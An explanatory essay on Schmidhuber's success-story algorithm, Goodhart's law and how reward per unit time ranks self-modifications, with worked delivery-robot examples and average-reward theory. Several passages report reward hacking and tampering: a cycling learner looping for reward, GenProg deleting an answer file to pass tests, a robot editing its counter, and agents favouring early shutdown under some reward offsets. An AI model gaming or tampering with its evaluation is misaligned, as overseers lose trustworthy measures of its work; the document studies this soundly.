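# Goodhart's law and reward per unit time as the sole criterion for a self-improving agent

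## What are reward, self-modification and Goodhart's law?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from reward. The program acts, its surroundings respond, and from time to time it receives a number, the reward, that is meant to show how well it is doing. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and his colleagues worked on reinforcement learning programs that could also rewrite their own rules of behaviour. The programs kept a rewrite only as long as they had collected reward faster since the rewrite than before it.

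Goodhart's law is the observation from economics that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once somebody optimises it. It is relevant to Schmidhuber's programs because they optimise reward per unit time and have no other criterion.

### Reward, policy and the learning loop

Suppose a delivery robot earns one point per parcel. At each moment it has some readings, such as its position, its battery level and the address on the next parcel. It picks an action, such as turning left, climbing the kerb or opening the hatch. The world changes a little, the robot sometimes earns a point, and the cycle starts again.

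The policy is the set of modifiable rules the robot uses to pick its actions. It might be a program, a neural network or a table of probabilities, with entries such as "at this junction, turn left with probability 0.8". Learning means changing the policy in response to the reward. If points have tended to follow left turns at that junction, a learning rule might raise the 0.8 to 0.85.

This is hard, partly because reward comes late. The robot gets its point at the door, many turns after the decision that saved or wasted ten minutes, and the learning rule has to assign credit to the right decision. The robot also sees only the results of what it tries. If it always takes the road it knows, it never finds the shorter one, so it has to use some of its time for experiments that may earn no reward.

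A person designs the reward. Schmidhuber (1994), in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, wrote that a user may have many tasks in mind and chooses how to translate performance on them into reward, while the system's only task is to maximize total reward. The robot's owner wants parcels to reach the right people, unbroken and before dinner, but the robot gets one point per parcel.

### Systems that change their own rules

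In an ordinary system, an engineer chooses a fixed learning rule. The robot's chance of turning left may change every day, but the rule for changing it does not. A self-modification is a change that a system makes to its own policy or to the code that learns the policy. A robot with this ability could alter how strongly it reacts to each point, how long it tests a new route before dropping it, or how often it stops work to look for improvements. These changes don't deliver parcels themselves, so any value they have comes from the later changes they make possible.

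In Schmidhuber's 1994 design, the policy was a set of probabilities for picking the next instruction in a simple programming language, close to machine code. Most instructions did arithmetic, moved data or acted on the environment, but two others raised or lowered the probabilities, so the policy could modify itself. The same probabilities determined how often those two instructions ran, so self-modification could make further self-modification more or less likely, or direct it towards one part of the policy. The design had no separate modules for learning or for learning to learn.

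When a system can change itself this freely, its designer will have trouble judging the changes. An engineer can study one learning rule and perhaps prove something about it, but nobody can do that in advance for every program a system might write into itself. Looking at changes one at a time doesn't help much either because, as Schmidhuber noted, two changes may each do harm alone but do good together. The changes also differ in kind, since one may alter a route, another the learning rule, and a third the charging schedule.

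To compare possible changes to the agent, the designer needs a single measure, and reward is already available. Several separate measures would leave conflicts unresolved. If a change brings more parcels per day but also more battery wear, the designer can't judge it overall until somebody decides how much wear an extra parcel justifies, and that decision combines the two measures into a single number again.

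Judging changes by a single number also requires very little knowledge of the world. In *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997) did not make the usual assumption that the present state contains everything relevant to the future. They credited each change with all the reward that came after it, including reward obtained through later changes, so an early change could get credit even if it only prepared for later ones.

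Schmidhuber called a self-modification "useful" when reward had come in faster since it began, but he distinguished this from true usefulness. The weak point is that the system never has proof that the change caused the gain. The gain may have been a fluke, and an observer who knew more might judge a change the system kept to be harmful.

### Why time enters the number

Schmidhuber and colleagues gave their learner a single life, running from time 0 to a time *T*, during which the clock never resets. Acting, trying out a new policy and computing the next change all use up that time. They objected that earlier methods left the time spent learning and testing out of the quantity they optimised. The standard guarantee for Q-learning, a popular method that estimates the value of each action in each situation, holds only for a learner with unlimited samples, which a machine that will wear out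 cannot collect.

Their remedy was to treat learning as an action that takes time, like any other. If the robot parks for an hour to run a statistical analysis of last month's traffic, that hour is included in the total time by which its reward is divided.

Write *R*(*t*) for all the reward received up to time *t*. The reward rate between an earlier moment *t*′ and *t* is then

(*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*′)) / (*t* − *t*′).

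The top line counts points. The bottom line counts every hour that has passed, whether the robot spent it delivering, testing or thinking.

In an invented example, a robot delivers 10 parcels an hour. It could learn by a quick method, which takes 5 hours and raises its rate to 14 an hour, or by a thorough one, which takes 100 hours and raises it to 16. It delivers nothing while it learns.

| Choice | Parcels if 200 hours remain | Parcels if 2,000 hours remain |
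|---|---|---|
| Learn nothing | 2,000 (10.0 an hour) | 20,000 (10.0 an hour) |
| Quick method | 2,730 (13.7 an hour) | 27,930 (14.0 an hour) |
| Thorough method | 1,600 (8.0 an hour) | 30,400 (15.2 an hour) |

The thorough method always ends with the best routes, but with 200 hours left it is worse than not learning at all. It is better than not learning only if more than about 267 hours remain, and better than the quick method only if more than 765 remain.

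Over a fixed period, total reward and reward per unit time rank choices the same way. Dividing by time becomes necessary when the periods differ in length, for instance when comparing a change made last month with one made yesterday. The success-story algorithm of Schmidhuber and colleagues relies on such comparisons to undo changes that were not followed by a higher reward rate.

### Where Goodhart's law comes from

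Charles Goodhart is a British economist who moved from the London School of Economics to the Bank of England in 1968. The Bank asked him to find out whether the demand for money, meaning the amount people and firms hold, could be predicted from incomes and interest rates. Goodhart (1997) recalled in *Whither Now?* that the results, published in 1970, suggested a fairly stable relation for both narrow money (M1) and broad money (£M3), which included interest-bearing deposits.

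The main banks had been under direct credit controls more or less continuously since 1939. If the relation was stable, the Bank could limit the growth of money with interest rates alone and remove the controls. It adopted a new policy on this basis in 1971. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of the paper that made him known outside economics, called the experience of running the policy "troublesome and at times unhappy". In 1972 and 1973 broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the relation broke down within a couple of years of his estimating it.

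His own explanation is about how banks and borrowers responded to the new rules, and has little to do with bad statistics. Banks competed hard for deposits and bid up the interest on large ones until some well-placed borrowers could, arguably, profit by taking out a loan and immediately depositing the money. Each round trip increased broad money without paying for any new house or machine.

Similar relations failed in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974. Goodhart noticed that the worst failure was almost always in the relation for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In Britain that was broad money, and the relation for M1 remained stable.

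Goodhart used the observation in what he calls a "jocular footnote" to a paper for a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference. In the wording that most writers quote, a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it as a means of control. In Goodhart's 1997 version, which omits "tend to", the regularity "will collapse" when a government relies on it for control. The milder wording fits his evidence better, since he wrote "almost always".

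Goodhart's original case also fits the slogan imperfectly, because it suggests that a measure under pressure can lose much of its accuracy without becoming worthless. Critics blamed the surge in money on lax policy, and Goodhart agreed that policy had been far too weak. Broad money rose and fell before inflation did, so the indicator still carried some information after the relation behind it had failed.

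The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her paper *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997) is about the audit of British universities. Her example is the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes students less as more people expect to get one. McIntyre (2000) points out that she was following Keith Hoskin's 1996 work on the history of accountability.

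McIntyre also compares the law to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, arguing that measuring a system usually disturbs it. The comparison is loose, because Goodhart's relation held up well enough under measurement and failed only after the Bank began using it to guide policy.

Goodhart's version of the law fits reward more exactly than Strathern's later one, because it is about a relation between two quantities rather than a single measure. The robot's owner has noticed a statistical regularity in which more points go with more satisfied customers. This regularity may hold for years while the robot operates normally, but it may fail once a learning rule searches for anything that brings in points. Later theorists distinguish four ways in which such a regularity can fail.

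### Proxy, reward hacking and reward tampering

A proxy is the quantity that a designer measures and optimises in place of the true objective. The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anybody can measure it. For the robot, the proxy is the number of points and the true objective is getting parcels to the right people. An evaluator is the code, test or person that scores behaviour. The robot's evaluator is a counter in the hatch, which adds a point whenever a parcel leaves the robot at a doorstep.

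Reward hacking means raising the proxy without a matching gain in the true objective. Suppose the robot finds it can work faster by leaving every parcel for a street at the first door. The counter still adds a point for each parcel, so parcels per hour go up, but the other households on the street don't get their parcels. Although the counter works as built, the counting rule was a poor proxy for what the owner wanted.

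Reward tampering is a form of reward hacking in which the agent changes the process that computes or delivers its reward. The robot might edit the file that holds the parcel count to show a larger number, or alter the counter's code so that each parcel counts as ten. The score then no longer matches the number of deliveries, even if wrong deliveries are counted.

Hacking and tampering have both happened in real systems. In 1998 researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute reported on a program that learned to ride a bicycle towards a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles near the start and collected reward on every lap. It hacked the reward but left the evaluator intact. GenProg, a program that repairs software by evolving new versions of it, was scored by a test that compared the software's output with correct answers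 in a file. It passed the test by deleting the file, which was tampering because the answers were part of the process that computed the score.

It can be hard to say what counts as tampering. A better counter might check each door against a stored map of addresses. A robot that edits the map has tampered, even though it never touched the counter, because the score depends on the map. A robot that sticks a false house number on a wall has changed only the street, but some would call that tampering too. Whether it is depends on how much of the world one counts as part of the evaluator.

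The distinction matters mostly because the two problems need different fixes. The owner can address wrong-door deliveries with a better rule, say by asking recipients to confirm, although the new rule is still a proxy and may have loopholes. A better rule doesn't help against an edited counter, since the robot can overwrite its result, so the owner has to put the counter out of the robot's reach. This protection is more urgent for a machine that rewrites code as part of its normal work than for one with a fixed program. Schmidhuber's 1994 system had such a safeguard. The procedure that compared reward rates was fixed, and the self-modification instructions could change only the policy's probabilities.

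A shorter route, a habit of using the first door and a doctored counter all raise the reward rate, so a system that judges its changes by that rate alone has no reason to prefer the shorter route. Does such a criterion make a self-modifying system better at its task, or does it teach the system to exploit the measurement? What features of the system, its surroundings or its evaluator determine which happens?

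## How does reward per unit time decide which self-modifications survive?

In September 1994 Schmidhuber had a learning program that searched for short programs that solved a task. Each time it found one, it slightly raised the probabilities of the instructions in that program before searching again. Schmidhuber wrote that its results looked, at first glance, more impressive than those of the system that replaced it, but he was dissatisfied because he had no principled way of adjusting the probabilities. An adjustment that suited one task might slow the search on the next, and the program could not detect this.

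His earlier attempts had a similar gap. In 1987 he described a hierarchy of genetic algorithms, which improve programs by random variation and selection. Each level evolved the variation rules for the level below. He later wanted a single system that contained all the levels, but he had no convincing account of how it should assign credit. His self-referential neural networks of the early 1990s assigned credit by gradient descent, which adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its error. That required repeating training sequences, which a machine with only one life can't do exactly. In November 1994 he proposed keeping a self-modification as long as reward per unit time since that modification was higher than it had been since each earlier one still in force.

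The method has had several names. Schmidhuber first called the whole approach incremental self-improvement. *A General Method for Incremental Self-Improvement and Multi-agent Learning in Unrestricted Environments* (Schmidhuber, 1999) drew on a June 1995 technical note that used the name "environment-independent reinforcement acceleration". By 1997 the undo procedure was called the success-story algorithm, or SSA. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, treats all of these as one underlying idea.

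### The stack and the checkpoints

To apply the criterion, the system has to store the policy as it was before each modification, along with the time elapsed and the total reward received by then.

The system keeps this information on a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at the top. Just before an instruction changes part of the policy, such as the delivery robot's probabilities at one junction, the system copies the old version of that part onto the stack. The stack also holds checkpoints, which the original papers call "tags". Each checkpoint is a pair of time and total reward, (*t*, *R*(*t*)). The copies above a checkpoint belong to changes the system made after it.

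In the version that Schmidhuber and colleagues published in 1997, the system repeats the following cycle until it dies:

1. It acts according to its policy until an evaluation falls due, or until the policy selects an action that would modify the policy.
2. If an evaluation is due, SSA looks up the newest checkpoint, *t*′, and the one below it, *t*″. If the stack holds only one checkpoint, the start of life serves as *t*″.
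3. SSA computes the reward rate from each of the two checkpoints to the present. If the rate since *t*′ is higher than the rate since *t*″, SSA puts a new checkpoint on top of the stack and the evaluation ends.
4. If the rate since *t*′ is lower or equal, SSA removes everything above that checkpoint, puts the old parts back into the policy and discards the checkpoint. It then returns to step 2 with the checkpoints that remain. If none remain, it sets a fresh one and stops.
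5. If the policy has selected a modification, the system copies the old parts onto the stack and makes the change.

The system keeps or discards all the changes between two checkpoints together, so it can finish a batch of changes that help only in combination before they are tested.

Undoing changes also takes time, which counts in the reward rates. The 1994 version repeats the comparison for this reason. While the system undoes one batch of changes, no reward comes in and every rate falls a little, which may push the next batch below its own threshold. The process can continue until the stack is empty.

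SSA restores only the policy, so it cannot reverse what the system has already done to its surroundings. For example, SSA can remove a bad rule that made the robot leave parcels in the rain, but it cannot undo any water damage to those parcels.

The 1994 version compared reward rates after every instruction, except while a sequence of self-modifications was still running, whereas the 1997 version did so only occasionally. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (Schmidhuber, 1997) explains that the policy itself determines when these evaluations happen, because rewards may arrive after unknown delays and the system has to learn how long to wait. This also gives the system some control over when it is tested.

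### A gain that does not last

Suppose the delivery robot has earned 50 points in its first 100 hours. At hour 100 it modifies its policy to stop returning to the depot between rounds. This saves travelling time, and by hour 110 it has delivered the six parcels it was still carrying, slightly faster than usual. Then it has nothing left to deliver. There is no earlier checkpoint, so SSA compares the reward rate since the change with the rate since the start of life.

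| Hour | Rate since the change | Rate since the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 6/10 = 0.600 | 56/110 = 0.509 | The change survives |
| 111 | 6/11 = 0.545 | 56/111 = 0.505 | The change survives |
| 112 | 6/12 = 0.500 | 56/112 = 0.500 | SSA undoes the change |

At hour 112 the two rates are equal. The rule requires the newer rate to be strictly higher, so SSA restores the old policy and the robot goes back to the depot.

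The second column of rates falls as well as the first, which makes the test look more complicated than it is. It amounts to comparing the rate since the change with the rate before it. Let *A* be the reward that came in between the older checkpoint and the newer one, over a time *a*, and let *B* be the reward since the newer one, over a time *b*. SSA keeps the change if

*B*/*b* > (*A* + *B*)/(*a* + *b*).

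Multiplying out gives *B*(*a* + *b*) > *b*(*A* + *B*). The term *Bb* appears on both sides, and without it the condition is *Ba* > *bA*, or

*B*/*b* > *A*/*a*.

The right-hand side is the rate between the two checkpoints, and the system can no longer affect it. For the robot, it is 50/100 = 0.5. The change survives as long as the robot has averaged more than half a point per hour since hour 100.

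If the robot previously earned 0.5 points an hour, a one-off gain of six points can protect a change for 6/0.5 = 12 hours. A gain of 60 points would protect the same change for 120 hours, and so would six points if the robot had previously earned only 0.05 an hour. A system that rarely gets reward therefore takes a long time to drop a change that happened to come just before a lucky streak.

The robot might also keep the change if it tests itself less often. Suppose it evaluates only at hours 110 and 130, and someone loads it with ten parcels at hour 120, which it delivers by hour 130. It then has 16 points in 30 hours, a rate of 0.533, and the change survives. The 1994 rule would have removed the change at hour 112, because it required the rate to stay higher at every moment after the modification was complete.

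### The success-story criterion

With several surviving checkpoints, the condition becomes a chain. Call their times *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on up to *t*ₙ, from oldest to newest. The success-story criterion at the present time *t* is

*R*(*t*)/*t* < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*₁))/(*t* − *t*₁) < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*₂))/(*t* − *t*₂) < … < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*ₙ))/(*t* − *t*ₙ).

Each term is a reward rate measured up to the present, and each starts later than the one before. The criterion is met only if the reward rate since the first surviving checkpoint is higher than the rate over the agent's whole life, the rate since the second is higher still, and so on.

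SSA enforces the whole chain by comparing only the two newest checkpoints. After the first checkpoint, it sets a new one only when a comparison has just succeeded, which means the reward rate over the stretch that just ended is higher than the rate over the stretch before it. Both stretches are in the past, so their rates never change, and each finished stretch therefore has a higher rate than the one before it. If the rate since the newest checkpoint is higher than the rate over the last finished stretch, it is also higher than the rates over all the earlier ones, and every inequality in the chain holds.

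An invented case shows how the chain breaks. The robot earns 50 points in its first 100 hours and then makes change A. It earns 40 points in the next 50 hours, makes change B, and then earns 50 points in the following 50 hours. At hour 200, roadworks close the district and all deliveries stop. The table shows the result for three possible times of the next evaluation.

| Next evaluation | Rate since the start | Rate since A | Rate since B | Result |
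|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 200 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 | A and B survive |
| Hour 250 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.50 | SSA undoes B only |
| Hour 300 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.33 | SSA undoes B, then A |

Neither change was related to the roadworks, but SSA has no information about causes. B goes first because it is newer and was held to a higher rate. SSA can reach an old change only after removing all the newer ones, so a change that survives for long becomes hard to remove. Schmidhuber saw this in his first experiments, where SSA rarely undid anything older than the ten most recent batches. Once the stack held 120 entries, the oldest 100 seemed safe for the rest of the system's life.

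The guarantee holds in any environment, whether or not the system can observe everything relevant, and for any method of generating changes. A modification might come from a random instruction, a neural network's learning rule or a long statistical analysis. Schmidhuber and colleagues also put a variant of Q-learning inside the cycle, for environments where its usual assumptions fail.

SSA guarantees only that, at the end of each evaluation, the surviving changes form a record of rising reward rates up to that moment. It does not guarantee that the robot will earn more this week than last, or that it will ever find the best policy, and Schmidhuber and colleagues say that no method could guarantee either in general. They also make no claim about how fast the system improves. A system that never modifies itself satisfies the criterion trivially, as does one that undoes everything it tries.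 If reward keeps falling whatever the system does, SSA can do no better than undo every change.

Because the clock never resets, the system has only one observation of each change, the reward rate since it was made. Between evaluations, it assumes that the changes that have survived so far will remain useful. *Goedel Machines*, Schmidhuber's paper on a later design that accepts a change only with a proof of its benefit, lists the reliance on such measurements among SSA's drawbacks.

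### The first experiments

Schmidhuber tested the system on two small tasks, which he described as illustrations. The first used 30 variables numbered 0 to 29. Every 1,000 time steps, the environment counted the variables whose value equalled their number, gave the system that count as reward, and reset them all to zero. The maximum reward was 30, and variable 0 contributed one point unless the system changed it, since its reset value already matched its number. The system started by choosing at random among 19 instructions, only one of which could write to the variables.

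With its two self-modification instructions switched off, the system averaged about 1.41 points per payoff over its lifetime, mostly from variable 0. With them switched on, its lifetime average was 18.7, including the early period before it had learned anything. It was averaging about 23.7 and still improving when the run ended after a million payoffs, or about half a day of computing.

The second task was a maze of 9 by 6 fields, seven of them blocked. The system got a fixed reward whenever it reached the goal and then began again from the same starting field. It could detect obstacles only in the four neighbouring fields, so many positions looked identical. Without self-modification, an average trip took 12,637 time steps. With it, the average fell to 79.7 steps by the end of the run, including the time SSA used.

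Progress came in bursts. In the maze, the system's best trip by time step 2.75 million took 83 steps, and it did not improve on that for another 5.28 million time steps. It then broke the record six times within 2.4 million time steps, reaching 32 steps. Schmidhuber interpreted this as a discovery that made further discoveries easier, and he found that many surviving changes had altered the probabilities of later self-modifications. At one point in the writing task, for instance, eight of the surviving changes affected the instruction that ends a self-modification sequence. This fits his interpretation, although a lucky find followed by easy refinements would produce a similar burst of progress.

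SSA discarded nearly all of the system's self-modifications. In the writing task, the system made 36,729 probability changes in its first million steps and 9,045 in the second million, but only 49 remained on the stack after those two million steps. At the end of the run, 185 remained, in 132 batches. The system also learned to modify itself less often, and after ten million steps it was making about 4,000 changes per million steps.

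In these experiments, self-modification under SSA worked far better than no learning. But the comparison system could not modify itself, so the experiments don't show how much of the improvement is due to the criterion. A looser rule for keeping changes might have done as well. Schmidhuber did not attempt a statistical evaluation or a comparison with other learning methods.

### Learning with and without the undo rule

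In the 1997 paper, Schmidhuber and colleagues made the missing comparison by running the same learner once by itself and once inside the SSA cycle. The learner, adaptive Levin search, was essentially the heuristic Schmidhuber was dissatisfied with in 1994. It is based on Levin search, which runs many candidate programs and gives each an amount of time proportional to its probability, so that it finds short, fast and likely solutions first. The adaptive version also raises the probabilities of the instructions in each successful program.

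The task was a maze of 23 by 23 fields with seven goals at increasing distances. The agent had to find goals 1 to 4 in the first ten rounds, and the experimenters then added one goal every ten rounds until it had to find all seven. Shorter routes earned more reward. Under the first method, the experimenters reset all probabilities whenever they added a goal. Under the second, the agent kept what it had learned.

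| | Adaptive search alone | With SSA |
|---|---|---|
| Total steps, with resets | 1,670,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Total steps, without resets | 1,820,000 | 873,000 |
| Surviving changes, with resets | 377 | 61 |
| Surviving changes, without resets | 996 | 63 |

SSA kept about 16% of the changes under the first method and 6% under the second, and the search became faster in both cases. Without SSA, carrying knowledge over from one set of goals to the next took more time overall than starting afresh, but with SSA it was the better choice. Old knowledge seems to have helped only when the system could discard the parts that were no longer useful.

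The figures in the table come from each version's best learning rate, the setting that controls how strongly one success changes the probabilities. Schmidhuber and colleagues tried 95 values between 0.01 and 0.95. With SSA, the agent solved all the tasks in acceptable time at every value, but without SSA or resets, only small values worked. This robustness may matter more than the gain in speed to someone who doesn't know the right learning rate in advance.

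Judging changes over a longer period let SSA undo one that suited goal 5 but made goal 6 harder to reach. The simplest program for goal 5 has four instructions. The agent drives forward until blocked and turns left, repeats this by jumping back eleven times, and then twice drives forward until blocked and turns right. The best program for goal 6 differs only in its last instruction, which has to be another jump. After finding goal 5, the adaptive search had made a right turn very likely in that position and a jump very unlikely. Schmidhuber and colleagues called this "overfitting", meaning learning that fits past cases so closely that it does worse on new ones.

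While the agent searched for goal 6, it earned too little new reward, so its reward per unit time since the recent changes fell. SSA undid changes until the chain of inequalities held again. Jumps became more likely, and the agent found goal 6 sooner than it otherwise would have.

The change had been excellent at the time, since it encoded the simplest solution to the current task. SSA had no information about goal 6 and removed the change only because the agent's later results were too poor. In this case, judging the change by reward over the whole period since it was made corrected a narrow success that would have passed a test on goal 5 alone, but only after the agent had lost time to the mistake. If goal 6 had never appeared, SSA would have had no reason to remove the change.

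Carrying knowledge over still had a drawback, which SSA reduced but did not remove. In the final round for each set of goals, when the agent knew the goals well, the agent that kept its knowledge needed 29,700 steps in total without SSA and 9,920 with it, compared with 6,910 and 6,230 with resets. Old knowledge had helped the agent find acceptable routes quickly, but not always the best ones. The paper's explanation is "evolutionary ballast" from earlier solutions. A criterion that counts all the time spent will favour keeping old knowledge when a decent solution found quickly earns more reward over a lifetime than a perfect one found slowly.

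### Learning to compute a function

In another experiment, Schmidhuber and colleagues again used a system that generates its own modifications from simple instructions. The system had to compute a series of functions, from *x* + *y* up to (*x* + *y* − *z*)⁸, and the experimenters gradually gave it harder ones as its reward rate rose. It earned one point for an answer within 0.0001 of the correct value and nothing otherwise.

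Random search would need about 10¹⁷ trials to find a program for the last function, by the paper's estimate, but the system computed it almost perfectly after about 10⁸. Its final program subtracts twice to obtain *x* + *y* − *z* and then squares the result three times. The gradual increase in difficulty probably explains much of this improvement, since each function is a step towards the next, and the paper has no run of this system without SSA for comparison. Of roughly 500,000 self-modifications, about 200 remained at the end. The stack grew and shrank as SSA removed changes that suited only the earlier functions.

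Soon after the start, the system also began to use its self-modification instruction much more often, and near the end, when it had little left to learn, it used the instruction less again. Nobody had programmed this schedule. Each modification took time, so once changes no longer brought more reward, a policy that made fewer of them earned more reward per unit time.

In another test, two agents had to open doors for each other. One agent fetched a key and opened a door, the other went through to fetch a second key and open a second door, and then either could reach the goal. The agent that touched the goal received 5 points and its partner 3. At first they reached the goal about once every 300,000 cycles. Across four simulations, the average trial was 60 times shorter after 130,000 trials.

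These tasks offered little room to tamper with the reward. In the writing task, the reward was the number of correct variables, which was exactly what the experimenter wanted. The system could write to much of its own memory, but not to the stack or the fixed procedure that compared the reward rates. In the mazes, reward came only from reaching a goal, and in the function task, only from a correct answer. The system could raise its reward rate almost only by doing the task faster or more often. So the experiments are evidence that the criterion can improve a system when the reward measures what the experimenter wants, but they hardly test what happens when the system could also raise its reward by other means.

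### What became of the algorithm

Schmidhuber continued to recommend SSA for years. In a one-page workshop summary, *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (2011), he called it "a very simple but general method waiting to be re-discovered".

An independent re-implementation in 2019 may help explain why few people had taken up SSA. *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* tested learners on twenty 13-by-13 mazes, with no signal that a trip had ended. In the ten hard mazes, the original kind of SSA learner reached about 2% of the best possible reward rate after 80 million steps, having learned little more than a general preference for moving in one direction. A deep reinforcement learner, which uses a large neural network to estimate the value of each action, reached about 40%.

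The poor result is probably due more to the instructions than to the criterion. The learner had to build every skill from additions, jumps and changes of probability, and even a simple way of recognising its position would have taken a long sequence of them. When the experimenters gave it the deep learner as one more instruction, which it could use or ignore, it reached 40 to 50%. It learned to rely on the deep learner near the goal and to override it in dead ends where the deep learner alone got stuck. But the difference from the deep learner alone was not statistically significant.

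The same experiments revealed a weakness in counting surviving modifications. Each life ended with a sudden peak of survivors, all of them recent. SSA had tested these only a few times and had not yet removed the ones that would fail in the long run. The newest part of a success story therefore always consists largely of modifications that have had little testing.

The review *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) called SSA an early promising example but noted that nobody had yet scaled self-modifying policies to modern neural networks. Ren, Chen and colleagues attribute this to the search space, because the early systems had to look for improvements among low-level instructions or raw network weights, where almost every change is useless. Large language models can propose changes in ordinary language and working code, so a much larger share of their proposals is worth testing.

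Self-improving programs have since become common, mostly as coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running software. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) cites the 1997 work as part of the history of these systems. Most of the agents it reviews rewrite their own code and use results on test tasks to decide which versions to develop further. SSA compared successive periods in the life of one system, whereas these methods usually compare many versions of an agent on the same tasks.

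## Is reward per unit time a good target even when the reward is correct?

Even if the delivery robot's points measure exactly what its owner wants and the robot cannot cheat, the owner still has to choose how to add up the points over time. Different methods can rank the same two policies differently.

### Total, discounted and average reward

Let *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and so on be the rewards at successive steps, and let *T* be the last step of the robot's life. The usual candidates are:

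- total reward, *R*(*T*) = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … up to step *T*
- discounted reward, *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …, where the discount factor *γ* is at least 0 and less than 1
- average reward, *R*(*T*)/*T*, or the limit of this ratio as *T* grows if life has no end.

When the lifetime *T* is fixed, total and average reward rank policies the same way. Both also give early and late rewards equal weight. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, finds this acceptable for a finite life but potentially catastrophic for an endless one. In his example, an agent can collect a single reward at any step *k*, and the reward is worth 1 − 1/*k*. An agent with 100 steps to live should wait until step 100, but an agent that lives forever always gains by waiting another step, so it never collects the reward.

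Discounting encourages the agent to collect reward early, but it also limits how far ahead the agent looks. With *γ* = 0.95, about half the total weight falls on the next 14 steps. Hutter points out that a horizon of five moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too short for chess, and that every horizon is too short for some task. Even an ideal reasoner that discounts can settle permanently on a slot machine that isn't the best one available, because the rewards from learning more about the others would come too late to count for much.

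Schmidhuber avoided both difficulties by giving his system a finite life and no discount factor. The system was designed to maximize its total reward over that life, and it compared reward rates as a means to that end.

### When the agent affects how long it runs

Total and average reward can rank policies differently when *T* depends on the policy. Suppose one policy earns 5 points by step 10 and then stops for good, while another continues to step 100 and earns 25. The first has the higher rate, 0.5 against 0.25, even though it delivers only a fifth as many parcels.

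The 90 extra steps bring in 20 points, or 0.22 a step. Those points are worth having, but they come at a lower rate than in the first ten steps, so they reduce the average. An agent that maximised its lifetime rate would take the best opportunities and quit as soon as the next ones offered a lower rate than its average so far.

Whether quitting is a mistake depends on how the freed time is used. If the owner can start the robot on an equally good new round at once, ten short rounds earn 50 points in 100 steps, and maximizing the rate has led to the better policy. If the robot goes into a shed after step 10, the owner loses 20 points.

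This problem could not arise in Schmidhuber's first experiments, because each main run lasted a billion steps whatever the system did. Outside the laboratory, it is harder to rule out. Hutter notes that people often decide how long to run a system based on how well it performs.

Total reward is not a safe replacement for reward per unit time, because when the agent's lifetime can vary, the behaviour that maximises total reward depends on where the designer sets zero. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) analyses an idealised agent that knows its environment and maximises expected future reward. It defines death as receiving no further observations, and proves that for such an agent this is equivalent to receiving zero reward for ever. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death. If the designer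 subtracts 1 from every reward, so that living always brings negative reward, the agent takes such an action whenever it can.

The same thing happens with the two delivery policies if the owner charges the robot 0.3 points for each step.

| Policy | Total | Rate | Total after the charge | Rate after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at step 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Continue to step 100 | 25 | 0.25 | −5 | −0.05 |

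The charge lowers both rates by 0.3, so their order stays the same, but the order of the totals reverses once the charge exceeds 20/90, or about 0.22 a step. A designer who uses total reward therefore has to decide what a step of running time is worth. A designer who uses the rate avoids that decision only because a longer life doesn't in itself raise the rate.

### What the long-run average leaves out

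Much of the theory of average reward gets rid of the lifetime problem by assuming that the agent runs for ever. The quantity to maximise is then the gain,

*g* = the limit of *R*(*T*)/*T* as *T* → ∞,

with *R*(*T*) replaced by its expected value if chance is involved. The limit need not exist. If an agent receives one reward of 1, then two of 0, four of 1, eight of 0 and so on, its average swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 for ever.

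Where the limit does exist, no finite loss changes it. Suppose robot A earns 2 points a step from the start, while robot B first does 1,000 points' worth of damage and then earns 2 points a step. After *T* steps, B's average is 2 − 1,000/*T*. That is 1 after a thousand steps, 1.999 after a million and 2 in the limit, so the two robots have the same gain. The same would be true if the damage were a billion points. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, call average gain "often too asymptotic" for this reason.

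The standard remedy is to break ties with a second quantity, the bias. It is the total amount by which an agent's rewards exceed or fall short of its own long-run average:

*b* = (*r*₁ − *g*) + (*r*₂ − *g*) + (*r*₃ − *g*) + …

Robot A has a bias of 0 and robot B has a bias of −1,000. A policy is bias-optimal if it has the highest bias among all policies with the highest possible gain.

Finding such a policy takes more work because the conditions for the best gain and the best bias form nested equations. Mahadevan (1996), in *An Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Computing Bias-Optimal Policies*, gave a method and tested it on a system that decides which customers to admit to a queue. The method used the queue much more efficiently than one that optimized only gain. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) gives an approximate method that first estimates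 the best gain and the actions compatible with it. It then solves a second average-reward problem, restricted to roughly those actions, to get close to the best bias.

Two policies can also tie on bias, so theorists have defined a series of further tie-breakers. A policy that is best at every level is called Blackwell-optimal, after the statistician David Blackwell, who described the idea in 1962. Equivalently, it maximises discounted reward for every discount factor close enough to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik's *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) recommends the criterion for problems with no natural discount factor. Every Blackwell-optimal policy also has the best long-run average, but a policy with the best average is not always Blackwell-optimal.

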